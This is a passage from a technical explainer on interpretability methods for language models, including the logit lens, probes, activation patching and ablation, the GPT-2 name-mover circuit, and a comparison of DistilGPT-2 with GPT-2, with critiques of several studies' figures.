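When a model gets a fact wrong, it may have lacked the right answer, or it may have had it and given another. Ruscio and Thompson tested each of their eight models, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works. They counted a failure when the correct answer's first token did not have the highest final logit among tokens containing a letter or digit.

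The answer still counted as readable only if the correct token's highest probability at any layer between 40 and 90 percent of the model's depth was higher than that of every decoy over the same layers. Each question had up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same kind. If a question asked where someone was born, the decoys came from other people's birthplaces, so a layer got no credit for merely showing that the answer was a place.

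They used three readouts: the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe, which is a small model trained to tell correct answers from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as correct. The results varied across the eight models:

| Readout | Share of failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
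| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three real readouts agree | 9.8–16.0% |

Guessing against eight decoys would succeed one time in nine, or 11 percent, and the control did about that well. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so the choice of candidates and the training method don't fully explain its success.

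This control is less informative about the logit lens, which has no training labels to randomise. The logit lens could also beat the decoys just by favouring common answers, because a common answer can be correct for many questions but appears at most once in any set of decoys. One could check this by using the logit lens to look for each answer in the hidden state from a different question of the same kind. If it still found the answer often, a preference for common answers would explain much of the original result.

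The two lenses also disagreed about which answers were readable. Ruscio and Thompson divided the number of failures that both lenses marked as readable by the number that at least one did, and found an overlap of between 0.36 and 0.59. If each lens had marked 100 failures, they would have shared between 53 and 74. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than a claim that the model "had" the answer to a particular question.

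The decoy test also doesn't show that the correct token ever ranked first. A correct birthplace at rank 800 would pass if every decoy ranked lower. These results show that a model can contain information about an answer without producing that answer, but they don't measure how often later layers displaced a correct token from first place.

Readable answers weren't especially close to ranking first, either. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state to point toward the correct token as strongly as in a typical success, which put that token first in 83.0 to 92.2 percent of all failures. They paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had missed by a similar margin. The edit worked less often on the readable failures in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five.

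### Do late layers suppress correct counts?

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a stronger claim about models that count letters. Each prompt is a question such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution", and the correct answer is always 1, 2 or 3. Most of the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models in the study were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Yet at most layers, simple classifiers could recover the count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

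The paper then applies the logit lens to wrong answers and tracks the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 points in the second-to-last feed-forward network, 9 in the last attention sublayer and 8 in the last feed-forward network. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all the growth came from the last feed-forward network, at about 7.5 points. These are averages over roughly 100 prompts, and results varied a lot between prompts. The paper concludes that the late layers suppress the correct answer.

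That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. All the prompts ended in a wrong answer, so the gap (the wrong answer's probability minus the correct one's) had to be positive at the output. If both tokens had almost no probability at first, as is common in early layers, the gap had to grow somewhere. It can also grow while the correct answer gains probability. If the correct answer goes from 10 to 20 percent and the wrong one from 12 to 40, the gap widens from 2 points to 20.

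Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", so its last layers may mainly add support for a default answer without removing support for the right one. To test this, the study would need to report the correct token's logit and probability at each layer, including on prompts that the model got right.

### From the final ranking to a token

DistilGPT-2's output is a set of logits, and a separate program turns them into a choice. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes rank 1, so the final ranking fixes the next token. Most other methods leave some room for lower ranks. With the earlier four-token vocabulary and its invented logits of 5, 4, 2 and −1, the chances of choosing each token are:

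| Decoding method | " mat" | " floor" | " table" | " moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70.4% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | <0.1% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 53.2% | 32.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| Top-k, k = 2, temperature 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, temperature 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% |
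| Top-p, p = 0.9, temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 0% |

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but never their order, as it did during DistilGPT-2's training. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-ranked tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100 percent. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, " mat" and " floor" together have 96.3 percent, so top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only those two. At temperature 2 they have 85.5 percent, so it also keeps " table".

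With plain sampling at temperature 1, the program picks a token other than " mat" almost 30 percent of the time. If ten positions in a row had these probabilities, it would pick the top-ranked token at all ten only 3 percent of the time. When sampling, the size of the top token's lead matters as well as the ranking. In Rana's successful runs, the forbidden word's first token still had an average probability of 22 percent, so a program that sampled could sometimes have produced the word.

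Beam search can choose a lower-ranked token without any randomness, because it keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities. Suppose the top-ranked token has a probability of 60 percent and its best continuation has 30 percent, for a total of 18 percent. The second-ranked token has a probability of 40 percent and its best continuation has 90 percent, for a total of 36 percent. Beam search can then choose the second-ranked token.

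The decoding method has a large effect on the text. Gera and colleagues used a diversity score that falls as a text becomes more repetitive. On prompts from Wikipedia, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.21 with greedy decoding and 0.96 with top-k sampling at k = 50, although the weights and readout were the same.

A program can also use an earlier layer's ranking when it makes the choice. Gera and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Medium, but they treated a preference at layer 12 of 24 as a reason against a token. Among tokens with at least a tenth of the leader's final probability, their method favours those whose probability grew most between the two layers:

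score = ln p(final layer) − ln p(layer 12)

If " mat" falls from 80 to 70.4 percent and " floor" rises from 5 to 25.9 percent, " floor" gets the higher score. Scoring tokens this way raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on LAMBADA from 43 to 55 percent, compared with 51 percent for the much larger GPT2-XL. At least on this benchmark, then, a strong preference halfway through GPT-2 Medium was often a sign of a shallow guess.

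### Words with several tokens or spellings

A ranking orders tokens, and many words consist of more than one. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, "Colosseum" takes four. If a word has two pieces, its probability is the product of two numbers from different steps:

p(word) = p(first piece) × p(second piece, given the first)

Suppose "co" has a probability of 30 percent and "pilot" has a 50 percent chance of following it, while "steward" has a probability of 20 percent as a complete word. "Co" ranks first, but "copilot" has a probability of only 15 percent, so "steward" is the more likely word. In the student's prompt, "steward" could also have been the start of "stewardess", which would fit the pattern better.

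A model can therefore produce the correct first token and still get the answer wrong. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit during generation, the correct first token appeared in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent. The edit affected only the first step, and the model still had to produce the rest of the answer.

Different spellings cause the opposite problem, because they divide a word's probability among several tokens. If " grey" and " gray" each have 20 percent and " blue" has 30, " blue" ranks first although grey is more likely overall, at 40 percent. Differences in capital letters and leading spaces split the probability further.

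Rana dealt with both problems when measuring how likely a word was at the output. The measure adds the probabilities of up to eight versions of the word, multiplying the probabilities of the pieces when a version takes several tokens. It counts a version only if the word ends there, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" doesn't. This is better than looking up one token's rank, but it's harder to do at a middle layer, where the later pieces don't yet have a position of their own. So Rana's layer-by-layer figures use only the first token.

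### Tokens further ahead

A hidden state can also carry information about words beyond the next one. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* with GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". They tried to recover "York" from the hidden state at "in", before the model had processed "New".

The simplest method was a linear map from that state to the final state one position later. At its best layer, it gave the model's second token in 29.2 percent of 1,000 test cases. A more powerful method copied the state into a run of the model on an unrelated prompt trained to bring out this information, which raised the figure to 48.4 percent.

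The second result may partly reflect the model's other input, "New", which is itself a clue to "York". However, a baseline that used only the preceding token was less than half as accurate, so the copied state must have helped. The test also included only cases where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly, which were probably easier than average.

The more powerful method was most accurate when the state came from a middle layer. An unexpected word near the top of a middle layer's ranking may therefore be one the model is likely to produce later, as with the Jacobian lens's "halfway" and "done" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If " York" ranked above " New" at layer 3, the cause could be early information about the following position rather than a mistake that later layers corrected.

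### What "considering" a token can mean

Someone who reports that DistilGPT-2 considered " is" after "The keys to the cabinet" might mean that the token was readable, favoured so far or chosen. Each claim needs different evidence:

- **Readable:** a named readout recovers the token from a hidden state more often than a suitable control does. The token may still rank far from the top.
- **Favoured so far:** the token ranks first at a given layer and position, or has a higher logit than a named rival. This can change in the next block.
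- **Chosen:** the decoding program has added the token to the text. Under greedy decoding the final ranking settles this, but with sampling it takes a record of the actual draw.

None of these guarantees the others. The PopQA answers were readable in many cases where the model output another token. The forbidden word gained probability until about layer 25 even in runs where the model later avoided it. Sampling may also produce a token that never ranked first at any layer. Alammar's plot is evidence only about whether DistilGPT-2 favoured " is" over " are" before the last layer.

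## Does a candidate's rank show what the model computes with?

Each block of DistilGPT-2 processes the hidden state through its own weights, not through the unembedding, so a token's rank at layer 3 is not an input to layer 4. The rank and the later computation depend on the same 768 numbers and often agree, so it is easy to mistake a high rank for proof that later layers use the token, or a low rank for proof that the layer lacks the information. To rule out either mistake, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see how the output changes.

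### A plural that the ranking misses

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and there is no normalisation. After layer 4, the state is (3, 1, 1) if the subject is "keys" and (3, 1, 0) if it is "key". The unembedding uses the first number as the logit of " is" and the second as the logit of " are", and does not use the third. Layer 5 adds (−1, 3, 0) if the third number is 1, and nothing otherwise.

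| Subject | State after layer 4 | Logits of " is" and " are" | State after layer 5 | Logits of " is" and " are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | (3, 1, 1) | 3 and 1 | (2, 4, 1) | 2 and 4 |
| "key" | (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 |

At layer 4, " is" leads " are" by the same margin for both subjects. At layer 5, " are" overtakes " is" only for "keys", as in the plot in *Finding the Words to Say*. An earlier layer had already stored the number of the noun, but the ranking doesn't reflect it until layer 5.

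The example also shows why a high rank can mislead. The token " is" ranks first after layer 4, but layer 5 doesn't use the first number. If that number were 0 instead of 3, layer 5 would still add (−1, 3, 0) for "keys". The early lead of " is" stays in the sum and so affects the final logits, but no later computation depends on it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found similar cases in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. They looked for neurons and other directions that strongly raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "lie" when read through the unembedding. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Some directions with equally clear readings had no effect on the verdict, and others pushed against it.

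A state can also keep information in a form that later steps can't use. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small transformers that run the same three blocks repeatedly. One model followed a chain of relations between entities, using one relation per pass. When they replaced the state of the relation due next with its state from two passes later, the model skipped that relation, and accuracy at that step fell to 9.4 percent. Adding one direction, averaged from earlier steps, restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The average couldn't identify the particular relation, so the later state must still have contained it.

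### What four methods can establish

Researchers commonly use four methods to go beyond a ranking. Here is what each gives on the three-number example, with the logit difference defined as " are" minus " is":

| Method | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Split the final difference for "keys", +2, by source | −2 from layers 0 to 4, +4 from layer 5 |
| Linear probe | Predict the subject from the state after layer 4 | The third number separates "keys" from "key" perfectly |
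| Activation patching | Copy the third number from the "keys" run into the "key" run | The difference changes from −2 to +2 |
| Zero ablation | Set the third number to 0 | "keys" changes from +2 to −2, "key" stays at −2 |

**Direct logit attribution** takes a single run of the model and splits the final logits among its parts. This is possible because the final hidden state is a sum of what the embeddings, attention heads and feed-forward networks add. If c is the vector that one part adds, its share of the logit difference between tokens a and b is

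share(c) = (1/σ) Σₖ (uₐₖ − u_bₖ) gₖ (cₖ − mean of c)

where g is the gain of the final layer norm and σ is the standard deviation of the whole final state. The shares add up to the logit difference, apart from a fixed amount due to the norm's bias.

σ depends on all the parts together. Suppose part A adds (2, 0, −2) and part B adds (0, 3, −3), and the norm has no gain or bias. The sum is (2, 3, −5), with a standard deviation of 3.56, so " is" has a logit of 0.56 and " are" has 0.84. B's share of the logit for " is" is zero, but without B, the standard deviation would be 1.63 and the logit would more than double, to 1.22. The shares therefore show how the actual logits add up, but don't predict what would happen if a part were missing.

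*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls its exact decomposition an accounting identity that does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Attribution also leaves out indirect effects. In the three-number example, whichever layer stored the plural gets no credit for doing so, although the answer depends on it.

A **linear probe** is a classifier that predicts a label, such as singular or plural, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If the probe predicts accurately, the layer contains that information, but later layers may not use it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes probes as giving only correlational evidence.

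**Activation patching** copies part of the model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then lets the rest of the model continue. If the answer changes, the copied part is enough to change it in that context. A larger patch supports a less specific conclusion. Copying the whole layer 4 state from the "keys" run would also give +2, but it wouldn't show that only the third number mattered.

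Liang and colleagues used patching to check a logit-lens result. In a second looped model, the lens showed the entities of a chain in order at successive positions. They replaced the state at position 5 with the one from a run that had a different starting entity but the same relations. In 90.6 percent of 64 cases, the top token at position 6 became the entity that followed from the copied one, and in 73.4 percent the final answer changed to match. This is much better evidence than the lens alone that the model computes each entity from the one before.

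**Ablation** removes a part or replaces it with a neutral value. A large drop in performance shows that the model relied on that part, but a small drop is ambiguous because other parts may compensate. The result also depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation turns "keys" into "key" in the example only because 0 is the value for a singular subject. Mean ablation would insert 0.5, which neither prompt produces, and resample ablation would insert the value from another prompt, either 0 or 1.

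Ahmad and colleagues put all three kinds of ablation on one scale. If m is the midpoint between a part's values on two paired prompts, Δ is the partner's value minus its own and v is the replacement, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A λ of +1 leaves the part unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its own value and its partner's, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Zero ablation of the third number has a λ of −1 for "keys" and +1 for "key", so it reverses the signal on the first prompt and does nothing to the second.

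### How GPT-2 picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) combined interventions with readouts through the unembedding in GPT-2, DistilGPT-2's 12-layer teacher. Each prompt mentions two names, repeats one and stops where the other should come next. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

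Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower kind of activation patching. It replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen destination, without letting the change pass through other heads. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names. Heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 did the most to raise the correct name's score. Wang and colleagues called them name movers because they attend mainly to the correct name and copy it to the output.

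"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether name mover heads copy names by taking the state at a name early in the model, passing it through a head's weights and the unembedding, and checking whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was there more than 95 percent of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The ranking shows what these heads write when they attend to a name, and path patching shows that what they write affects the model's answer.

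Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower those names' logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output, the name appeared in the top five 98 percent of the time. Someone looking only at the top of the ranking for 10.7 would miss the name the head attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident and so reduce the loss from its mistakes in training.

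The name movers output "Mary" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce their attention to "John". These four heads carry information about which name was repeated and where it first appeared. To measure the effect of each kind of information, Wang and colleagues changed the output of the earlier heads that detect the repetition. Changing only the position lowered the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as patching the four heads did, while changing only the name had less than 8 percent of that effect. GPT-2 therefore relies heavily on a position in the text. Much like the third number in the example, that position has no entry in the vocabulary, so it can't appear in a ranking of tokens.

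### Why removing the name movers changed little

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads made up for the loss. Ablation alone would have made the name movers seem unimportant, even though they had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

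Ahmad and colleagues changed the outputs of the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps toward their values on a prompt with the two names exchanged. The contributions of seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit, including five of the seven backup heads, changed roughly linearly. If the backup heads switched on when the name movers failed, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped.

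All seven heads contributed more to the answer as the name movers' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that this opposition is already present in the intact model, and that ablation releases it. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as the next head, so much of the apparent repair may be 10.7 suppressing the correct name less when the name movers promote it less. These results are good evidence against a simple switch, but they come from ten heads on one task, and other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

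The experiment also showed that mean ablation can be uneven. On average, it put 9.6 and 9.9 midway between their values on the two prompts, but it pushed 9.6 outside the range between those values for 40 percent of prompt pairs, and 9.9 for 8 percent.

### Later tests of the circuit

Other researchers have confirmed parts of this account. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified all three name movers and both negative heads from GPT-2's weights alone. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, where one active negative head seemed to push down the repeated name specifically.

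The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head replaced by its average output, it kept 87 percent of GPT-2's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when random sets of heads were removed, but with a targeted search, the researchers found sets that made them differ by as much as 3.09 points, so the circuit leaves out something important.

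In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the circuit does not reproduce most of GPT-2's mistakes. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5 percent of the prompts that GPT-2 got right but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Average scores hide this because GPT-2 makes so few errors on the task. It made 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with it more than 99 percent of the time. Restoring 63 combinations of heads and positions raised the share of reproduced errors on that set from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

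In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the heads they had to patch to transfer the answer from one prompt to another at least 90 percent of the time. GPT-2 needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture needed two each, although all six were 98.9 to 99.8 percent accurate. GPT-2 was trained differently from the other five, which might explain the gap. But with a 95 percent threshold, models that differed only in their random seed also needed different numbers of heads. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that two models use the same mechanism.

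### Interventions on subject-verb agreement

Finlayson and colleagues included DistilGPT-2 in a study of subject-verb agreement across five sizes of GPT-2. They changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, then measured how much of the effect on the verb they could reproduce by changing single neurons. In sentences such as "The mother behind the cars approves", the neuron effects were largest at layer 0 and in the upper-middle layers, and fell to zero in the last layers. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects kept rising through the layers. The patterns were similar across model sizes.

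Finlayson and colleagues took this as a sign of two mechanisms for agreement. The difference may partly reflect where they changed the neurons. The last layer's state at the final position feeds directly into the output step, so an effect of zero in that layer suggests that they changed neurons at an earlier position, probably the subject. In that case, the drop would show only that attention had already carried the noun's number to other positions. If this also happened in DistilGPT-2 for "The keys to the cabinet", the final position would hold the noun's number before layer 5.

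Their results also complicate the idea that the model defaults to the singular. In GPT-2 Medium, the preference for the correct verb form was stronger with plural subjects in every sentence type. The test used ordinary verbs, whose plural form has no ending, so any default in favour of " is" may not apply to other verbs.

Two other studies intervened on agreement in GPT-2. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) used path patching and direct logit attribution to find a circuit that chooses "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". A small fraction of the model performed nearly as well as the full model on simple prompts, but harder prompts needed substantially more of it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found a single direction for grammatical number in GPT-2 and several larger models. Changing the state along that direction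 reversed the number of the verb, which shows that the models use the direction. A probe alone would not show this.

### Testing the cabinet sentences in DistilGPT-2

Comparing layer-by-layer logit differences with patching could help answer Alammar's question of whether layer 5 chooses the verb largely by itself or completes the work of earlier layers:

1. **Build the prompts.** Combine "key" or "keys" with "cabinet" or "cabinets" to make four sentences, and add a few hundred sets with other nouns. Alammar's two sentences differ in both nouns, so patching between them would mix the effect of the subject with that of the nearest noun. Each patched pair should differ only in the subject and have the same number of tokens.
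2. **Check the output.** Let D be the logit of " are" minus the logit of " is". It should be positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Prompts that DistilGPT-2 gets wrong should form a separate group, since they may depend on different parts of the model.
3. **Measure D at every layer.** Apply the final layer norm once at each layer, which Ecco does not do. Then subtract the singular prompt's D from the plural prompt's D. This gap largely cancels any general preference for " is".
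4. **Patch each layer and position.** Copy one hidden state at a time from the plural run into the singular run, and compute

   recovery = (D after patching − D singular) / (D plural − D singular)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it changed D by the full difference between the two prompts. Repeating the patch with a different noun as the donor tests whether the state carries grammatical number. If it does, a state from another plural subject should work about as well, and a state from another singular subject should change little.

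"The keys to the cabinet" should have five tokens, so patching each token after each of the six layers takes 30 patches. Some of the results are known in advance and can be used to check the code. Patching "The" must give 0, because that token comes before the subject. After layer 5, the last layer, patching " cabinet" must give 1 and patching any other position must give 0, because only the final state at " cabinet" determines the logits.

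The remaining results would support different explanations:

| D and the gap across layers | Patching | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|
| D is already positive for "keys" before layer 5 | Not needed | Ecco's missing norm caused the late reversal |
| The gap is near zero until layer 5 | " cabinet" gives high recovery at layer 3 or 4 | The final position already held the number, but the unembedding missed it |
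| The gap is near zero until layer 5 | " keys" gives high recovery through layer 4, " cabinet" only at layer 5 | Attention in layer 5 brings the number from the noun |
| The gap grows steadily, but D stays negative until layer 5 | Recovery at " cabinet" also grows steadily | Support for " are" builds up against a default preference for " is" |

Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" in the "keys" prompt tests whether the early preference for " is" comes from the nearest noun. If D becomes positive at an early layer, the nearest noun is the likelier cause. If D stays negative, the preference probably comes from something else.

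Direct logit attribution can show what layer 5 adds by dividing its contribution between the twelve attention heads and the feed-forward network, and patching each of these separately can test the result. Ablation is also less ambiguous here than in GPT-2's name-mover layers, because only layer 5's feed-forward network and the final norm can respond when a head in that layer is removed. No result could show that layer 5 does everything alone, however, because " key" and " keys" are different tokens from the start.

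The results should include the spread across prompts as well as the average. If patching " cabinet" at layer 3 gave a recovery of 1 for half the pairs and 0 for the rest, the average of 0.5 would suggest that the state always held part of the information, when it held all of it in some sentences and none in others.

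## Does DistilGPT-2 reach its predictions the way GPT-2 does?

DistilGPT-2 sometimes reaches its predictions the way GPT-2 does. It continues number sequences using attention heads that closely resemble GPT-2's, at a similar fraction of its depth. But given two names to choose between, it usually ranks the wrong one higher, while GPT-2 is nearly always right. Haskins and Adams studied both tasks in the two models, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied the names task and a task comparing years. Many of the similarities they found, and some of the differences, probably come from the six GPT-2 blocks that Hugging Face copied into DistilGPT-2 before training it.

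### Continuing a number sequence

In the number task, a prompt such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." continues in the same pattern and stops just before the next number, which the model must supply. Haskins and Adams scored each model by the logit difference between the correct number and the last number in the prompt. Over 100 prompts, the difference averaged 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. Even a difference of 3.75 makes the correct number about 43 times as likely as the last number in the prompt, so both models can do the task.

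With the logit lens, the correct number appeared at layers 9 and 10 in GPT-2 and at layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. Counting from zero, layer 9 is the tenth of GPT-2's twelve blocks and layer 4 is the fifth of DistilGPT-2's six, so the number first appeared after five-sixths of the blocks in both models.

The two models also had heads with matching roles. Haskins and Adams paired them by their attention patterns and checked the roles with patching and probes. To measure how much each model relied on a head, they replaced its output with an average from corrupted prompts and recorded how far the model's score fell:

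| Role | GPT-2 head | Fall in score | DistilGPT-2 head | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 4.4 | 33.18% | 2.4 | 87.73% |
| Moves them to the last position | 7.11 | 41.64% | 3.11 | 72.83% |
| Computes the next number (successor head) | 9.1 | 34.94% | 4.1 | 77.57% |

These percentages make the heads look more different than they are, because each is relative to the model's own score and DistilGPT-2 starts from a lower one. In logits, removing the successor head lowers GPT-2's score by about 2.1 points and DistilGPT-2's by about 2.9. For the head that moves the numbers, the drops are 2.5 and 2.7. DistilGPT-2 is still much closer to failing without its successor head. It would favour the correct number by only 0.8 points, or a little over 2 to 1, while GPT-2 would favour it by 4.0, or about 53 to 1.

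The same caution applies to the average over all attention heads and feed-forward networks. Removing one of them lowered the score by 3.06 percent on average in GPT-2 and 12.24 percent in DistilGPT-2. But GPT-2 has 156 of these parts and DistilGPT-2 has 78, so spreading the same total effect over half as many parts would double the average. When the percentages are converted to logits and added up, DistilGPT-2's total is only about 28 percent higher than GPT-2's. Most of DistilGPT-2's fragility on this task therefore comes from having fewer parts and starting with a smaller lead. Haskins and Adams also found larger average losses in the student model for two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with a 16-layer model distilled from it.

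Their probes show that information about the next number can be available before the number emerges through the logit lens. They trained classifiers to predict the next number from the residual stream after each attention sublayer. In GPT-2, accuracy was 29.4 percent at layer 7, 75.3 percent at layer 8 and 94.3 percent at layer 9. Much of the information was therefore available at layer 8, before head 9.1 had run and one layer before the number emerged through the lens. In DistilGPT-2, accuracy peaked at 77.6 percent at layer 4, the same layer where the number emerged through the lens.

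### Matching layers by depth

A layer in DistilGPT-2 needs a suitable partner in GPT-2 before anyone can compare their rankings. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested two ways of pairing them on 1,000 texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They averaged the hidden states over each text's positions and compared the models with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = H_XY / √(H_X · H_Y)

CKA starts with a table for each model of the similarity between each pair of texts at one layer. H_XY measures how well the two tables agree, and H_X and H_Y compare each table with itself. A CKA of 1 means the two layers arrange the texts the same way.

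Late in the network, pairing the two models' layers by number gave a CKA of 0.314, while pairing them by proportional depth gave 0.790. DistilGPT-2's layer 5 is therefore more like GPT-2's layer 11 than GPT-2's layer 5. Early layers had a CKA of almost 1 under both schemes, since both pair layer 0 with layer 0.

High CKA doesn't guarantee similar token rankings. CKA ignores rotations, so the hypothetical rotated GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* could get a perfect CKA score against the original even though the logit lens fails on it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also measured cosine similarity, which does depend on the coordinates. Late in the network, it was 0.385 when layers were paired by number and 0.969 when they were paired proportionally. This is better evidence for shared coordinates, but a few coordinates with large values in every text could produce a high cosine similarity without making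 the rankings agree.

The proportional scheme pairs each DistilGPT-2 layer with a GPT-2 layer by multiplying its number by 11/5 and rounding to the nearest whole number. This gives 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, the same GPT-2 blocks that Hugging Face copied to initialize DistilGPT-2. Each layer is therefore paired with the block it started from. Another reason for the last pair to be similar is that DistilGPT-2's cosine loss compared the two models' final hidden states.

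Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compresses the teacher's sequence of representations into fewer steps. That describes the result well, but the student already had this arrangement when training began. Testing whether distillation also produces it would require training a six-layer student from random weights and repeating the comparison.

A small error in pairing the two models' layers can greatly change the measured similarity. In a separate analysis of learned features, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a cosine similarity of 0.184 when they paired DistilGPT-2's layer 0 with GPT-2's layer 1, and 0.989 when they paired it with GPT-2's layer 0.

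### Problems in the logit-lens comparison

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also compared how often the actual next token ranked first at each layer. They call their readout a tuned lens, but its formula has no trained translator, so it is the plain logit lens. They describe pairing DistilGPT-2's layers 3 and 4 with GPT-2's layers 7 and 9, but their results use GPT-2's layers 6 and 8, which their formula for pairing layers would give if it always rounded down.

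The results give a difference d and a ratio r for each pair instead of the accuracies themselves. The ratio is DistilGPT-2's accuracy divided by GPT-2's. Judging by the signs, d is GPT-2's accuracy minus DistilGPT-2's, so

GPT-2's accuracy = d / (1 − r)

and multiplying the result by r gives DistilGPT-2's accuracy:

| DistilGPT-2 layer | GPT-2 layer | d | r | Implied GPT-2 accuracy | Implied DistilGPT-2 accuracy |
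|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 1.13 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | −0.039 | 2.10 | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | −0.021 | 1.32 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 6 | −0.030 | 1.28 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 8 | −0.068 | 1.35 | 19% | 26% |
| 5 | 11 | +0.006 | 0.97 | 20% | 19% |

The first five rows are plausible. The 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible* had a similar accuracy at layer 8, 22.7 percent. But its accuracy rose to 39.0 percent at the output, while the last row implies only about 20 percent for GPT-2. TinyStories should be easy text for GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured the model's perplexity as 11.54 on these stories and 33.02 on the Wikipedia-based WikiText-2.

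The last row also implies that DistilGPT-2's final block lowered its accuracy from 26 to 19 percent. Rounding in the published figures makes the 19 percent uncertain, but it can't explain the whole drop, because the final accuracy could be at most about 25.4 percent and the accuracy at layer 4 at least about 25.8 percent. It would be strange for a model trained on its final predictions to predict better one block earlier. One possible cause is that the final state was normalised twice, the mistake Ruscio and Thompson found in their own work. Or r may be an average of ratios from separate texts, in which case this calculation doesn't recover the accuracies.

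The comparison of layers with the same number has a clearer error. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that DistilGPT-2 does worse at every layer, with a ratio of up to 3.95 at layer 4. But by their own definition, a ratio above 1 means that DistilGPT-2 does better. The implied accuracies at layer 4 also show DistilGPT-2 ahead, with 26.2 percent to GPT-2's 6.6 percent. This makes sense, because DistilGPT-2 has only one block left to run at that point and GPT-2 has seven.

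If the first five rows are right, correct tokens reach rank 1 somewhat earlier in DistilGPT-2 than in GPT-2, relative to each model's depth. The size of this effect is unclear, especially at layer 4, where the comparison uses GPT-2's layer 8 instead of layer 9.

### Heads that the student inherited

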